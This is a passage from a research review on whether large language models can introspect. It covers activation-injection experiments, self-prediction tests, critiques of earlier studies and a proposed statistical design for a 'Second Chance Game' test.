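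Song and colleagues, including all three researchers from the grammar study, tested whether the temperature reports relied on information that only the reporting model had. They had already found that the reports followed the style requested for the sentence. They then gave GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash the sentences written at temperatures of up to 0.5 or at least 1.5. Each model received the sentence, its subject and the requested style, and had to classify the temperature as high or low.

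The model that wrote a sentence was no better than a different model at judging the temperature used to generate it. When models read sentences in a fresh conversation, they were also no better at judging their own than other models'. Accuracy was no better than chance in every case. We should expect this if the judgments depend only on style. A model that always answers "HIGH" after a crazy sentence and "LOW" after a factual one will be right half the time if high and low temperatures are equally common for each kind of sentence.

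The comparison slightly disadvantages the writer. It reported its temperature while still running at that temperature, so its reports were noisy at high settings, while the outside judges all ran at temperature 0. The comparison in fresh conversations avoids this problem and gave the same result.

There was little reason to expect a model to have privileged access to its temperature, because the decoder's temperature setting can affect the model's later steps only through the words already chosen, which anyone can read. The experiment is good evidence that models don't reliably report their temperature, but it provides little evidence about whether they can report their internal states, such as which answer they currently favor.

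### Is a causal link enough?

Everyone in this dispute agrees that an accurate report isn't introspection if it is unconnected to the model's internal state. They disagree about whether a causal link between the state and the report is enough for introspection.

The best argument for the lightweight definition is that a stricter one may exclude people. Comşa and Shanahan point out that many philosophers and psychologists doubt that we have direct, privileged access to our own minds. On their view, we often work out what we think or feel much as we do for other people, by interpreting speech and behavior. If this counts as introspection in a person, it seems unfair not to call it introspection when a model interprets its own writing. A model with a hidden reasoning stage could do this before the user saw any text, which would be quite like a person noticing their own thoughts.

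Song and colleagues reply that researchers want models to introspect because the models' reports could tell us things that would be harder to find out otherwise. If an outsider can reach the same conclusion by the same method, there is no reason to prefer the model's report. Song and colleagues therefore count a process as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about a model's internal states than a third party without special knowledge of the situation could get with the same amount of computation or less.

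An outsider with a full copy of a model and unlimited computing power could calculate anything that the model does, so no model could qualify without the condition about computation. Under that condition, a model would qualify if it could use little computation to report something that an outsider could discover only through a computationally demanding analysis of its internal activity.

But this definition creates a problem for self-prediction, because an outsider who wants to know what Llama would answer can ask it the question. That takes about as much computation as asking Llama for a forecast, and at temperature 0 it should be right nearly every time, while Llama's forecasts in Binder's experiment were right 48.5 per cent of the time. So if the outsider may run the model, Binder's result doesn't meet the definition, and neither would any forecast of a short answer. Song and colleagues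 allow the outsider to prompt the model in their temperature example, yet they cite Binder's result as evidence of privileged access. The definition works better for internal states, which an outsider can't observe just by asking the question.

Lindsey's stricter definition excludes the elephant sentences, because the link there runs through text. Singh and colleagues require more than privileged access, but they acknowledge that some philosophers think we find out whether we believe something by considering whether it is true. A model that works out an answer to find out what it would say does something very similar.

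Comparing a model's forecasts with an outsider's is more useful than the lightweight definition's causal test for deciding whether the model knows what it would have said. Almost any accurate forecast has some internal state among its causes, so nearly every success in this report would pass the causal test. That test would not distinguish a model that knows its own answer from one that knows which answer is popular.

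### Controlling a state that nobody else can see

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, apply a strict form of the outsider test to control instead of prediction. They say a model has strict privileged access to a quantity if an observer who sees only the model's input and output can't reliably recover the quantity, but the model can access it because its internal states encode it.

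Their experiment copies a neuroscience method in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a score, without knowing what it measures. The researchers told a model to output the same sentence on every turn and to maximize a score. A classifier calculated the score from the model's internal activity, for example by estimating the probability that the sentence was positive. If that probability was 0.70, the model saw a score of 70. A second condition reversed the score, so the model saw 30, and a third used a random score.

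Each session lasted 50 turns. If a model could find and control the hidden quantity, its internal activity should become more positive when the score rewarded positivity than when the score was reversed. The sentence stayed the same, so the model couldn't succeed by writing something more cheerful. After each turn, the researchers asked the model, outside the feedback loop, whether the sentence was positive or negative.

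Aoki and colleagues tested two Llama and two Qwen models at five depths, using sentences that varied in sentiment, moral acceptability or truth. Of 120 tests, 45 showed a significant difference in the right direction. With their correction for multiple tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, only about two of these should be false positives, so chance is a poor explanation. But the effects were all small, as the classifier's output differed by less than half a standard deviation. They were also unevenly spread, with 24 of the 45 coming from sentiment and 19 of the 45 from Qwen3-8B.

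Even these effects may not involve control. In the sentiment experiments shown in detail, the sentence seemed increasingly positive over time in all three conditions. Once the classifier rated it above 50, a model rewarded for positivity would see high scores, and a model with the reversed score would see low ones. Because high scores are good news, seeing them may have made the internal activity more positive without the model discovering what they measured. This would also explain why sentiment gave the most significant results. Aoki and colleagues could test this by replaying one session's scores to a model in another, so that the scores no longer depended on that model's own activity.

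Success would have been strong evidence of privileged access, but failure is much less informative, as Aoki and colleagues acknowledge. A model could have private information about its next answer and still fail, because it has to discover what the score measures and change its internal activity while still writing the same sentence. The Second Chance Game requires much less, since the model only has to identify one likely answer and avoid it.

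## Is the model reading its own state, or noticing that something is unusual?

In self-prediction tests, researchers have to work out afterwards whether the model could have inferred the answer from the input. They can avoid this problem by altering the model's internal activity and asking the model about it. A researcher can run the same prompt many times and make the alteration on only half of the runs. Because the prompt is always the same, if the model reports something different on the altered runs, the alteration must have caused the difference. The researcher also knows exactly what changed and can check the reports against it.

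Lindsey used this method on nine of Anthropic's Claude models. A language model computes in successive layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers for every token. To find the pattern for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded one layer's numbers just before the model replied to "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for 100 other words. He could then add this pattern to the model's activity in a different conversation. If $h$ is the normal activity, $v$ the pattern and $\alpha$ the chosen strength, the altered activity is

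$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

### A word the model did not choose

One of Lindsey's experiments comes close to asking a model whether it knows what it would have said. He showed a model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked what word came to mind. Before the model could reply, he inserted a random word, such as "bread", as its answer. He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models usually said, correctly, that it was an accident.

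Lindsey then added the pattern for the inserted word while the model was reading the sentence, before the word appeared. Claude Opus 4.1 called the word an accident significantly less often. It also made up reasons for having chosen it, although its reason for "bread" was so odd that it backed down.

He ran 50 random pairings of sentence and word, with two controls. In the first, he added the pattern for a different random word, to check whether any disturbance would make the model accept the inserted word. In the second, he added the matching pattern only after the inserted word, while the model was reading the question about it, and this did not have a similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended on what was in its activity before the word appeared.

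Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effects, and many of the other models showed smaller ones. The smaller effects may not be real, because Lindsey took each model's best result over all the layers and strengths he tried. Suppose a model's true rate of calling the word an accident is 80 per cent at every setting. With 50 trials per setting, chance alone would typically put the lowest of 20 independent results about 10 points below that.

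Lindsey describes two ways a model could recognize a word it did not choose. It could use the text to work out again what it would have said, or refer back to what it had been about to say. If Opus 4.1 had used only the text, the added pattern should have made no difference, so it must have used its earlier activity to some extent.

But this activity may not be a record of an intention. "Bread" is a natural response to another of Lindsey's sentences, "Fresh bread was baking in the oven". Adding the pattern for bread to a different sentence may have a similar effect, by making the word fit what the model has just processed. Lindsey suggests that the model checks how likely the word was, given its earlier activity. Such a check would help predict text in general and wouldn't need a separate representation of what the model meant to say.

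A model in the Second Chance Game could use a similar check. If its activity already leans towards A when it rereads the question, it could use that leaning after the message to avoid A. Lindsey's result makes this more plausible, but his models only had to judge a word they were shown, whereas a model playing the game has to come up with the word on its own.

### Can a model detect an added concept?

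In another experiment, Lindsey told the models that he would inject "thoughts" into their activity on half of the trials, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4.1 detected the concept and named it correctly about 20 per cent of the time. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the detection before or while naming the concept, so that it couldn't infer the concept from its own words.

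None of the released models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an added pattern. Lindsey also asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and the patterns did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes. Random patterns with no known meaning had to be much larger before the model reported any, and even then it reported only 9 in 100.

When he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, an added concept raised the rate of yes answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested any awareness of the concept. A model might therefore notice that something is wrong without knowing what it is.

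### Two conditions for introspection

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in the strong sense. One is privileged access, which Lindsey's design guarantees. The other is second-order computation, which means the report must come from a state that represents something about another of the model's states, for example that its answer was a guess.

Singh and colleagues illustrate the second condition with a simple alarm. Suppose that adding a pattern makes the model's activity unusually large, and that large activity directly raises the probability of the sentence "my activations were altered". The reports would be accurate and the alteration would cause them, but nothing in the model would need to represent its activity as its own. They also compare introspection to an ability that only some programs have, which is to obtain descriptions of their own stored values as well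 as use them.

They found that some earlier experiments did not even establish privileged access. In one, by Ji-An and colleagues, a model read sentences about everyday actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or hate her. The researchers sorted the sentences into two groups by the model's internal activity, showed the model examples with their group labels, and asked it to label new sentences. The model did this better than chance, apparently by using information about its own activity.

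But the groups also followed the meaning of the sentences. In one version, the researchers had found the relevant direction in the model's activity by training a classifier to recognize unethical actions, so a model could succeed by judging ethics. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training that classifier, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the larger group. In another version, the researchers used the direction along which the activity varied most. A classifier given only the model's initial numerical codes for the words did at least as well as the model.

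A second experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, used prompts that contradicted what a model had learned, such as a claim that George Auriol worked in London when the right answer was Paris. The researchers measured how strongly each answer appeared in the model's activity, and the model had to place that strength in one of three groups. Singh and colleagues gave a classifier only the initial codes for two names, such as "George Auriol" and "London". The classifier chose the right group for the learned answer more often than the models did, scoring 50 per cent against 46 for Llama 3 70B and 57 per cent against 48 for Gemma 3 27B.

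The classifier learned from 450 labelled cases, before some were repeated to balance the groups, while the models saw only 30 examples. Its result therefore shows that the names contain enough information to do this well, but not that a model could extract that information from 30 examples. This still undermines the original conclusion, because passing a test isn't evidence of privileged access if the input alone is enough to pass it. The result doesn't show that the models lack such access. They may also find the shuffled version hard because it asks them to learn an arbitrary pattern from examples.

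### When only the prompt is unusual

Lindsey's detection experiment has a different weakness. On every trial with an added pattern, the model's activity is both altered and unusual, so the model could be responding to either when it says yes. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding trials in which they didn't alter the activity but began the prompt with an odd instruction, such as "You are obsessed with" followed by a concept. They call this the "gaslight" condition.

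They used five open models because people outside Anthropic can't alter the activity of the models Lindsey tested. Asked to choose between an injected thought and no injection, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B did well on Lindsey's original task, with very few false alarms. But they also often reported an injected thought when only the prompt was odd. Gemma 3 27B never reported an injection when nothing had happened, but it reported one in 10.9 per cent of trials with a real injection and 48.5 per cent of trials with an odd prompt. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B also confused injections with odd prompts, while Qwen2.5-72B almost always answered that nothing had happened.

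This confusion may partly reflect the limited choice of answers. A model that reads a passage insisting that it is obsessed with apples might reasonably say that someone has put a thought into its mind. Singh and colleagues therefore offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. The models still failed to tell the two kinds of interference apart reliably. Here are Llama 3.1 70B's answers to one of the two prompt wordings:

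| What the researchers did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injected thought" | Answered "manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Added a pattern | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Used an odd prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The model noticed the added patterns quite well. It reported some kind of interference on 78 per cent of those trials, and on only 34 per cent of the trials where nothing had happened. But it was poor at identifying the kind of interference. When it reported any, it chose "injected thought" 52 per cent of the time after a real injection and 38 per cent of the time after an odd prompt. Even this small difference may overstate the model's ability, because the researchers selected the layer and strength at which it detected injections most accurately.

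The bottom row is harder to interpret. The model could have identified the odd instructions just by reading the text, yet on more than half of those trials it answered that nothing had happened. This looks more like a failure to understand the task than a failure to introspect, so it weakens the inference from the three-answer version. Singh and colleagues claim only that success on Lindsey's task isn't sufficient evidence of introspection, and that passing their harder version wouldn't establish second-order computation either.

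### Detection without identification

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, examined what the models know when they report an injection. They repeated Lindsey's detection experiment on two very large open models, using 821 concepts:

| Model | Highest detection rate at any layer | Highest rate of correct naming at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% |
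| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% |

Neither model gave a false alarm, but only 30 Qwen trials and 50 Llama trials had no injected pattern. When Qwen detected an injected pattern but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple". The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words, whatever concept the researchers had injected.

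The correct names may not have come from detection, because an added pattern also makes a model more likely to talk about the concept. To test this, the researchers stopped adding the pattern once the model began its reply. Qwen's detection rate barely changed, but it named the right concept much less often when the pattern had been added to a middle or late layer. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words on average, while correct ones could take 43. This suggests that Qwen first detected a disturbance and only later came to name the concept.

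Lederman and Mahowald regard this as a form of introspection in which the model detects a disturbance in its own processing without access to the content. They have some evidence against the idea that anything unusual makes a model report a disturbance. When they replaced the models' opening "Ok" with an irrelevant word such as "Bread", neither model gave a false alarm. But one odd word is a much weaker disturbance than a prompt that emphatically describes the model as obsessed with bread, so this result doesn't settle the disagreement with Singh and colleagues.

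Other controls show that some of these reports are only loosely connected to the question. At one layer and strength, the added patterns led Qwen to say it felt as though it had hands in 29 per cent of coherent replies. In 16.3 per cent, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts in itself more often than this, so the effect was not just a tendency to agree. But at many other layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself.

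A model may also detect a disturbance without reporting it. In trials where the models denied any injection, Lederman and Mahowald found that the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times as much as they did without an injected pattern. Later layers suppressed the "yes". A test based only on a model's answers could therefore miss information that the model has.

### What this means for a changed answer

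In the Second Chance Game, a model can't work out which letter to avoid from a general sense that something is unusual, but that sense might be enough to change its answer. The game's prompt could disrupt the model's decision the way an odd prompt affected Singh and colleagues' models, without the model using any information about what it said or would say.

The neutral re-ask can't rule this out because it doesn't include the claim that the answer was wrong. If that claim affects the model enough to swap its top two options, the model will switch to its second choice more often in the game than after the neutral re-ask, and its entropy won't necessarily rise.

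Lindsey's experiment with the inserted word handles this problem better than his detection experiment does. The pattern for "bread" makes a model accept "bread" more readily than a pattern for some other word does. Merely noticing that something is unusual can't explain this difference, because the effect depends on the pattern matching the word. The Second Chance Game lacks an equivalent control, which would be a prompt that is just as disturbing but gives the model no reason to avoid this particular answer.

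### What evidence from inside the model would look like

Singh and colleagues describe three findings that would strengthen the case for a second-order representation. For a state that supposedly means "I would answer A", the first is that the state appears whenever the model would answer A, even if a researcher rewords the question or reorders the options. The second is that the model also uses the state for other purposes, such as forecasting its answer or expressing doubt about it. The third is that the state can be separated from whatever usually goes with it. For example, it should be present when a misleading hint would make the model answer A by mistake, but absent when most people would answer A and the model would not.

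A more basic question is whether the model's answer and its report of that answer have the same internal cause. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, tested this by training Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional customers, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each customer had random weights for five features, such as noise and price, but the training data showed only which product each customer chose. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each feature.

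After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices matched the intended weights well (correlation 0.82), but its reports correlated only weakly with the weights behind its choices (0.25). After 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. The reports had become accurate even though the training included no reports.

Atkinson and colleagues used these two versions to build 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same new customer's choices, but only the one built on the later version could report the weights accurately. The researchers then estimated how much each part of the newly trained parameters contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two sets of contributions. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation, the average similarity was 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others.

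To check that these estimates reflected real causes, they switched off all but the parts that mattered most for one task, then tested the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the training's effect, so choosing and reporting seemed to share more parts in these models.

The result is less general than 32 pairs might suggest, because all the accurate reporters came from one version of the model and all the inaccurate ones from another. Any other difference between those two versions could also have affected the similarity. The scores overlapped too much to classify a single model with confidence. A shared cause also need not involve self-knowledge. The model might store Gregor Samsa's preferences as facts about Gregor Samsa, then use those facts both to choose for him and to describe the choice.

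For the Second Chance Game, the equivalent evidence would be that the same activity makes a model answer A at baseline and avoid A after the message. Weakening that activity should then make the model less likely to do either. This would rule out a general disturbance, but not a learned habit of lowering the probability of whichever option is leading, because that habit would use the same activity.

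Training might give models a more direct way to report such states. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained open models to answer questions about their own computation, such as which token they had ranked third at a given point and how high their entropy was. For some questions, a model had to identify which of its experts, or specialized parts, a layer had relied on most for a particular word. One of the models has 256 experts per layer, so guessing would rarely work. Geiping reports that models can learn to answer a range of such questions without losing their other abilities.

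A model trained this way might be able to name its second choice. But Geiping asks about text earlier in the same conversation, so the model can draw on activity it still has. In the game, the model would have to report how it ranked the options when it reread the question, which may differ from its ranking at baseline. Geiping also doesn't require the report to come from a dedicated monitoring process, because he thinks showing that a process is second-order is as hard as settling the original question about introspection.

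## What would a stronger test look like?

Most doubts about the Second Chance Game come from other explanations that predict nearly the same results as self-modelling. A stronger test has to create situations where their predictions differ from those of self-modelling. The design below is our proposal, and as far as we know nobody has run it as a whole. Many of its parts come from published experiments, and for each step we cite the source or say that the idea is ours.

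1. Ask every question about 100 times in the ordinary way, with the options in different orders, and record how often the model chooses each one. This stops a researcher from mistaking a chance result, or a liking for one letter, for the model's real answer. Ackerman sampled three Claude models repeatedly, and we add the reordering.
2. Keep the old answer out of the prompt, so that the model can't copy it or read which option to avoid. Ackerman already does this.
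3. Put every question to the model under four conditions: the ordinary question, the neutral re-ask, a message that its own answer was wrong, and a message that another respondent's answer was wrong. The neutral re-ask measures context noise. The last condition, which is our addition, detects models that react to any report of a wrong answer.
4. Include questions on which two models have different baseline answers, and test both models on them. Otherwise a model could succeed by avoiding the answer that most models would give. Ashuach and colleagues selected questions that only one of two models got right, and we extend the idea to any difference in answers.
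5. Include questions that the model answers with near certainty, because moderate noise rarely changes those answers. This step is ours.
6. Bar written reasoning in one arm of the experiment and allow it in another. This separates models that can anticipate an answer from models that have to write it down first.
7. Ask the model in a separate conversation what it would answer, and test whether correct forecasts go with successful changes, question by question. This guards against reading self-knowledge into changes that have another cause. The forecasting method follows Zeng and colleagues, and the link to the game is ours.
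8. Simulate respondents that guess, choose badly, add noise or avoid their own answer, and measure which one best fits all the answers together. This replaces separate pass marks, which a mixture of strategies can satisfy. The set of respondents is ours.
9. Choose the prompts on one set of questions, then fix the analysis and report results from another set. This stops a researcher from keeping whichever version happened to work. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, followed this procedure in a large test of self-prediction. On their first set of data, models seemed to have an advantage in predicting themselves on two evaluations, but it disappeared on the second set.

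### Finding the baseline answer by repeated sampling

Four options can appear in 24 orders, but four rotations are enough to put each option under each letter once. A researcher could run each rotation 25 times, for a total of 100 runs. If the true rates for B and C are 30 and 15 per cent, as in the running example, the researcher would rank them wrongly about 7 per cent of the time with 40 runs and about 1 per cent of the time with 100.

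When a provider doesn't return token probabilities, researchers can use the same frequencies instead. That would have let Ackerman include GPT-5 and the larger Claude models in his second-choice and entropy tests. If the probabilities are available and the model answers with a single letter, researchers need only one run per rotation, because they can average the probabilities.

Sampling has two limits. It says little about very unlikely options. If all 100 runs give A, the chance of some other answer could still be as high as about 3 per cent. And an entropy calculated from a small number of runs tends to be too low, because some possible answers don't turn up. For $M$ options and $n$ runs, the average shortfall is roughly

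$$\frac{M-1}{2n}$$

With four options, the estimated entropy is too low by about 0.015 nats on average for 100 runs and 0.075 for 20. A researcher who used 100 runs at baseline and 20 in the game would therefore see entropy fall by about 0.06 nats even if nothing had changed. That is nearly as large as the 0.072 fall that *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* reports for GPT-4o on SimpleMC. The simplest remedy is to calculate both entropies from the same number of runs.

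Hiding the old answer seems to do little harm. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced Gemma's first answer with "xx" and gave no advice, its average confidence stayed within 0.001 of the ideal value, although overconfidence on some questions could have cancelled out underconfidence on others. Rewording the message can't replace hiding the answer, because Gumaan traced most of the copying to the presence of the text itself.

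### Whose answer was wrong?

The two messages about a wrong answer should differ only in whose answer it was. A model that reacts only to the word "incorrect" should then change its answers about equally often in both conditions.

In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) found that the name attached to an answer can matter even when the model has no knowledge of what it said. They first had seven models write arguments for wrong options. Each model then answered the question in a new conversation, and if it was right, the researchers showed it one of its own arguments for a wrong option. Half the time, they added a note saying that the model had produced this reasoning in an earlier session.

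With the note, the models abandoned an average of 55.7 per cent of their correct answers, up from 48.7 per cent without it. The increase was 18.7 percentage points for a small Qwen model but only 0.5 for Llama 3.1 8B, which abandoned 97.3 per cent of its correct answers even without the note. Kumaran's Gemma likewise gave extra weight to an answer presented as its own. In both experiments, the models seem to have favoured whichever answer the researchers labelled as the model's own.

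So the words "your answer" could raise or lower the change rate by several points without any self-modelling. We therefore need to know which option the model avoids, as well as how the change rates differ between the two messages.

Questions that two models answer differently can show this. Suppose that at baseline model 1 answers A and model 2 answers B, the most popular answer among other models. After the neutral re-ask, each model chooses its own answer 80 per cent of the time and the other's 12 per cent. The table shows what happens if the message lowers one option's score by 2.

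| | Model 1 chooses A | Model 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| After the neutral re-ask | 80% | 80% |
| If both models avoid the popular answer, B | 89% | 35% |
| If each model avoids its own answer | 35% | 35% |

In the middle row, the average change rate rises by about 18 percentage points even though neither model is avoiding its own answer as such. To correct for this, we can calculate for each model

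$$L = \ln\frac{\text{share of runs with its own answer}}{\text{share of runs with the other model's answer}}$$

After the neutral re-ask, $L$ is 1.90 for both models. If both avoid B, $L$ rises by 2 for model 1 and falls by 2 for model 2, so the average doesn't change. If each avoids its own answer, $L$ falls by 2 for both.

Noise would also lower $L$ in both models, because it makes any leading answer less dominant. The message about another respondent should cause similar noise, so a researcher can correct for it by subtracting the fall in $L$ after that message from the fall after "your answer was wrong".

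This subtraction may be too strict on questions where everyone agrees. A model told that another respondent was wrong may predict that the respondent gave the same answer it would have given, and so avoid that answer. On questions where the models disagree, the researcher can name the other model. A model that can predict both answers then has reason to avoid its own answer when told that its own was wrong, and the other model's answer when told that the other model was wrong.

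A model that had only learned to lower the leading option when it reads "your answer was incorrect" would still pass, so the researcher could also ask for the letter after the old answer, as described earlier.

### How rare are disagreements?

How many questions are suitable depends on how often the models disagree. In the earlier example, two models gave matching answers on 56 per cent of a question set, so about 450 questions would provide 200 disagreements.

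Stronger models disagree less, so a test needs more questions to find the same number of disagreements. The best model in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* was right 90.5 per cent of the time. Two models at about that level might each be right on 90 per cent of a set and both miss 6 per cent. If they gave the same wrong answer to 87 per cent of the questions they both missed, the average rate in that benchmark, their answers would differ on only about 9 per cent of the set. Finding 200 disagreements would then take roughly 2,300 questions, or fewer if the questions were harder.

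Models from different companies may still disagree too rarely for the test. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two. Experimenters should therefore do a pilot run before choosing models.

Ashuach and colleagues point out that models tend to be less certain on questions where they disagree. Context noise will also be stronger on those questions, so the neutral change rate has to be measured on them rather than on the whole set.

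### Questions with a certain answer

In the earlier calculation, random score shifts changed half of the answers to questions like the running example, but only 3 per cent of answers with a baseline probability of 0.97. If the game often changes these high-probability answers, noise of that size can't be the reason.

However, a model that is nearly certain also has the best reason to disbelieve the message. One remedy is to use questions that the model confidently gets wrong, so that the message is true, though the model can't tell. Another is to say in the prompt that the new answer must differ from the old one, whether or not the old one was right. This removes the reason for keeping A, but it also makes D a sensible choice, because the model no longer has to look for a correct answer. We would run both versions and compare how often the model moves to its second choice.

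The extra instruction may not have much effect. When Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, the rate at which it gave up correct answers fell only from 7.9 to 7.3 per cent.

### With and without written reasoning

The model should reply with a single letter in the arm without reasoning and have a high enough output limit to finish its reasoning in the other. Lee argues that short output limits can make correcting a mistake and giving in to pressure look like the same tendency, because a model that reaches the limit can't complete the reasoning that separates them. He tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the effect may be smaller in stronger ones.

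Each arm needs its own baseline, since reasoning can change a model's answers and even whether it replies. Blandfort and Pawar found that Claude Sonnet 5 answered one kind of question about its past behaviour with reasoning on but refused it with reasoning off. If the baseline came from one mode and the game from the other, the effect of changing modes could be mistaken for a response to the message.

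### Do forecasts predict the changes?

A stronger test would ask the model, in a separate conversation, which option it would choose. If the model uses the same knowledge in the game, it should avoid its old answer more often on questions where its forecast was right. Confidence could also produce this pattern, because it affects both the model's forecasts and whether it changes its answer, so the test would compare questions with similar baseline probabilities.

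A stronger test would also ask the model to predict what a capable AI model in general would answer, as a control, because its predictions about itself may be no more accurate. Blandfort and Pawar measured twelve models on nine evaluations, one of which recorded how often a model abandoned correct answers under pressure in each academic subject. They then showed the models the exact questions and asked them to predict their own rates. These predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with the models' behaviour. Predictions about "capable AI agents in general" had a correlation of 0.28, which was not significantly different. The average of other models' predictions about themselves had a higher correlation, at 0.35.

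Blandfort and Pawar found no clear improvement in self-knowledge in the newest models they tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They suggest that a single answer may be easier for a model to report than a rate, because the model represents the answer while it processes the question but doesn't represent a rate over many situations in any one run. Their result therefore doesn't settle what would happen in our design, but it shows that a model's good forecast of its own behavior may contain nothing specific to that model. We would count only the accuracy that the model's own forecast adds to the general one.

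A low correlation can also result from too few runs. Blandfort and Pawar estimate a "noise ceiling" for each comparison, which is the correlation that a perfect predictor would reach given the noise in the measured behaviour. If the true change rates on different questions average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the ceiling for $n$ runs per question is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04}{0.04 + 0.21/n}}$$

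where 0.04 is the variance of the true rates and 0.21 the average variance of a single run. The ceiling is 0.40 with one run per question, 0.81 with ten and 0.89 with twenty. A correlation of 0.35 would be close to perfect in the first case and poor in the last.

### Comparing simulated respondents

Ackerman's separate pass marks are hard to meet, even for a model that really does avoid its own answers. If it has an 80 per cent chance of passing each of four independent tests, it passes all four only 41 per cent of the time. The pass marks can also be too lenient for a model that combines strategies, as the earlier calculations with noise and guessing showed.

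A direct comparison uses all the answers at once. Let $n_i$ be the probability of choosing option $i$ after the neutral re-ask, and $s_i$ its probability under a particular strategy. A simulated respondent that uses the strategy on a share $w$ of the questions chooses option $i$ with probability

$$w\,s_i + (1-w)\,n_i$$

For guessing, $s_i$ is 0.25 for every option. For choosing badly, it is 1 for the least likely option. For added noise, it is the baseline probability recomputed at a higher temperature. For avoidance, it is 0 for the baseline answer, and the other options keep their baseline proportions. The researcher estimates $w$ and the temperature from some of the questions, then sums each respondent's log probabilities for the model's actual answers on the rest. The respondent with the highest total fits best.

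Here is how two answers would contribute. The first question is the running example, and the second has baseline probabilities of 0.97, 0.02, 0.007 and 0.003. After the neutral re-ask, the model chooses A 80 per cent of the time and B 16 per cent on the first question, and A 98 per cent and B 1.4 per cent on the second. Each respondent uses its strategy half the time, and the noisy respondent has a temperature of 2.

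| Simulated respondent | Chance of B on the first question and A on the second | Chance of B on both |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 12.6% | 2.7% |
| Chooses the least likely option | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| Adds noise | 19.9% | 1.4% |
| Avoids its own answer | 18.6% | 12.9% |

If the model changes its uncertain answer but keeps its near-certain one, noise fits the result slightly better than avoidance. If it changes both, avoidance fits about nine times as well as noise. Much of the evidence for telling the two apart therefore comes from questions with near-certain answers.

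Singh and colleagues note that researchers who study human confidence use comparisons of this kind to separate rival theories. Kumaran and colleagues made one for Gemma by fitting several statistical models of its confidence. The best model gave separate weights to supporting and opposing advice, both when the old answer was shown and when it was hidden. Its estimated score on data left out of the fitting was 17,036, against 14,614 for the next best, with standard errors of about 200. The model had been fitted to factual questions, but it also predicted Gemma's behaviour well on mathematics.

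Before drawing conclusions from such a comparison, the researcher should generate artificial answers from each respondent and confirm that the method identifies which respondent produced them. The researcher should also check that the best-fitting respondent reproduces the real results, including the change rate and the second-choice share, because the best of the four explanations may still fit poorly. We would also add a respondent that avoids the most popular answer and a noisy one whose option scores shift up or down at random, since flattening and score shifts have different effects.

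### How many answers are enough?

We inferred that GPT-4.1 changed roughly 60 answers on GPQA. That is enough to distinguish its second-choice share of 57 per cent from a chance level of 33 per cent, but a comparison with noise is more useful. In the running example, a model that avoids A and keeps the other options in proportion moves to B in 60 per cent of its changes, and a model at double the temperature does so in 47 per cent.

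For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between a rival's share $p_0$ and the true share $p_1$, with the usual 5 per cent threshold, the number of changed answers is about

$$\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

By this calculation, a test needs about 120 changed answers to detect a difference between 60 and 47 per cent. With only 60 changed answers, the chance of detecting it is about one half. If the model changes 40 per cent of its answers, the test would need 300 questions to get 120 changes.

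The test will probably need more changed answers than this, because some answers would have changed anyway. Suppose context noise causes half of the changes and sends 80 per cent of those to the second choice. The two predicted shares of changed answers that go to the second choice are then 70 and 64 per cent, and telling these apart takes about 440 changed answers.

Repeating the same questions is a poor way to reach that number. If two runs of the same question have results that correlate at 0.5, 20 runs of that question give about as much information as two independent questions. Nikeghbal and colleagues account for this by treating the question as the unit when they calculate intervals, and anyone who uses our design should do the same.

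Using the same questions in every condition helps because it removes differences in difficulty between conditions. Suppose the change rate is 50 per cent after "your answer was wrong" and 40 per cent after "another respondent's answer was wrong", and the two conditions give different results on 30 per cent of the questions. With one run per condition, about 235 shared questions would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With separate questions, each condition would need about 385.

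With 600 questions, and with 100 ordinary runs per question and 20 in each of the other three conditions, one model would have to give 96,000 replies in each arm. This is practical when each reply is a single letter, but long reasoning takes much more compute, so the second arm might use fewer questions or runs. Nikeghbal and colleagues tested arguments from other models at only one length because their full design would have needed more than 1.7 million calls.

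### Showing that nothing changed

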